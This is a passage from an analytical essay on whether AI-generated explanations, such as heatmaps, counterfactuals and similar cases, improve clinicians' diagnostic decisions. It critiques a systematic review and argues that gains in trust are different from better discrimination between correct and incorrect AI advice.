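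The counts also weight every study equally, regardless of size. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias. Their search terms included "surveys" and "questionnaires", which would tend to bring up studies of opinions. The review includes none of the eight chest X-ray experiments compared above. Some would not have qualified, since the review covers only AI-generated explanations. For the same reason, it left out a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, in which neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

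Ud Din and colleagues think explanations by example are more promising than heatmaps. This seems to conflict with the result that typical images did worse than boxes, but much of their evidence is not about typical images. Their strongest study, with 118 participants, used counterfactuals, versions of the patient's own image altered just enough to change the AI's prediction. A counterfactual shows what in the patient's image the AI is responding to, so in that respect it is more like a box than another patient's X-ray. The participants were not medical experts, and the differences were in how well they understood, trusted and liked the explanations, so the study does not show that the explanations would improve diagnosis.

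Higher trust can't settle that question, because trust would also rise if an explanation simply made physicians more willing to accept any advice. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and a display makes physicians accept 80% of its advice instead of 70%, regardless of whether the advice is right, their accuracy on a yes-or-no question rises by 8 percentage points. Their ratings of the AI may well rise too, even though they have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

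A more informative measure is the gap between how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with the score alone accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 42.3% of wrong ones, a gap of 30.1 points. With the heatmap, they accepted 82.1% and 49.2%, a gap of 32.9 points. They agreed with the AI considerably more often, but the gap widened by only 2.8 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

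Other studies in the review separate trust from performance more directly. In one on breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the AI's explanations grew more detailed, while their trust did not change. In another, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, including ones the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output, so clinicians may be wrong when they report that an explanation was clear.

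Both studies in which explanations improved safety came from the same research group, and they included 10 and 16 clinicians. One showed clinicians reasons for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases instead of a heatmap. The group designed both displays to make clinicians weigh the alternatives before accepting an answer. In the study with similar cases, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.
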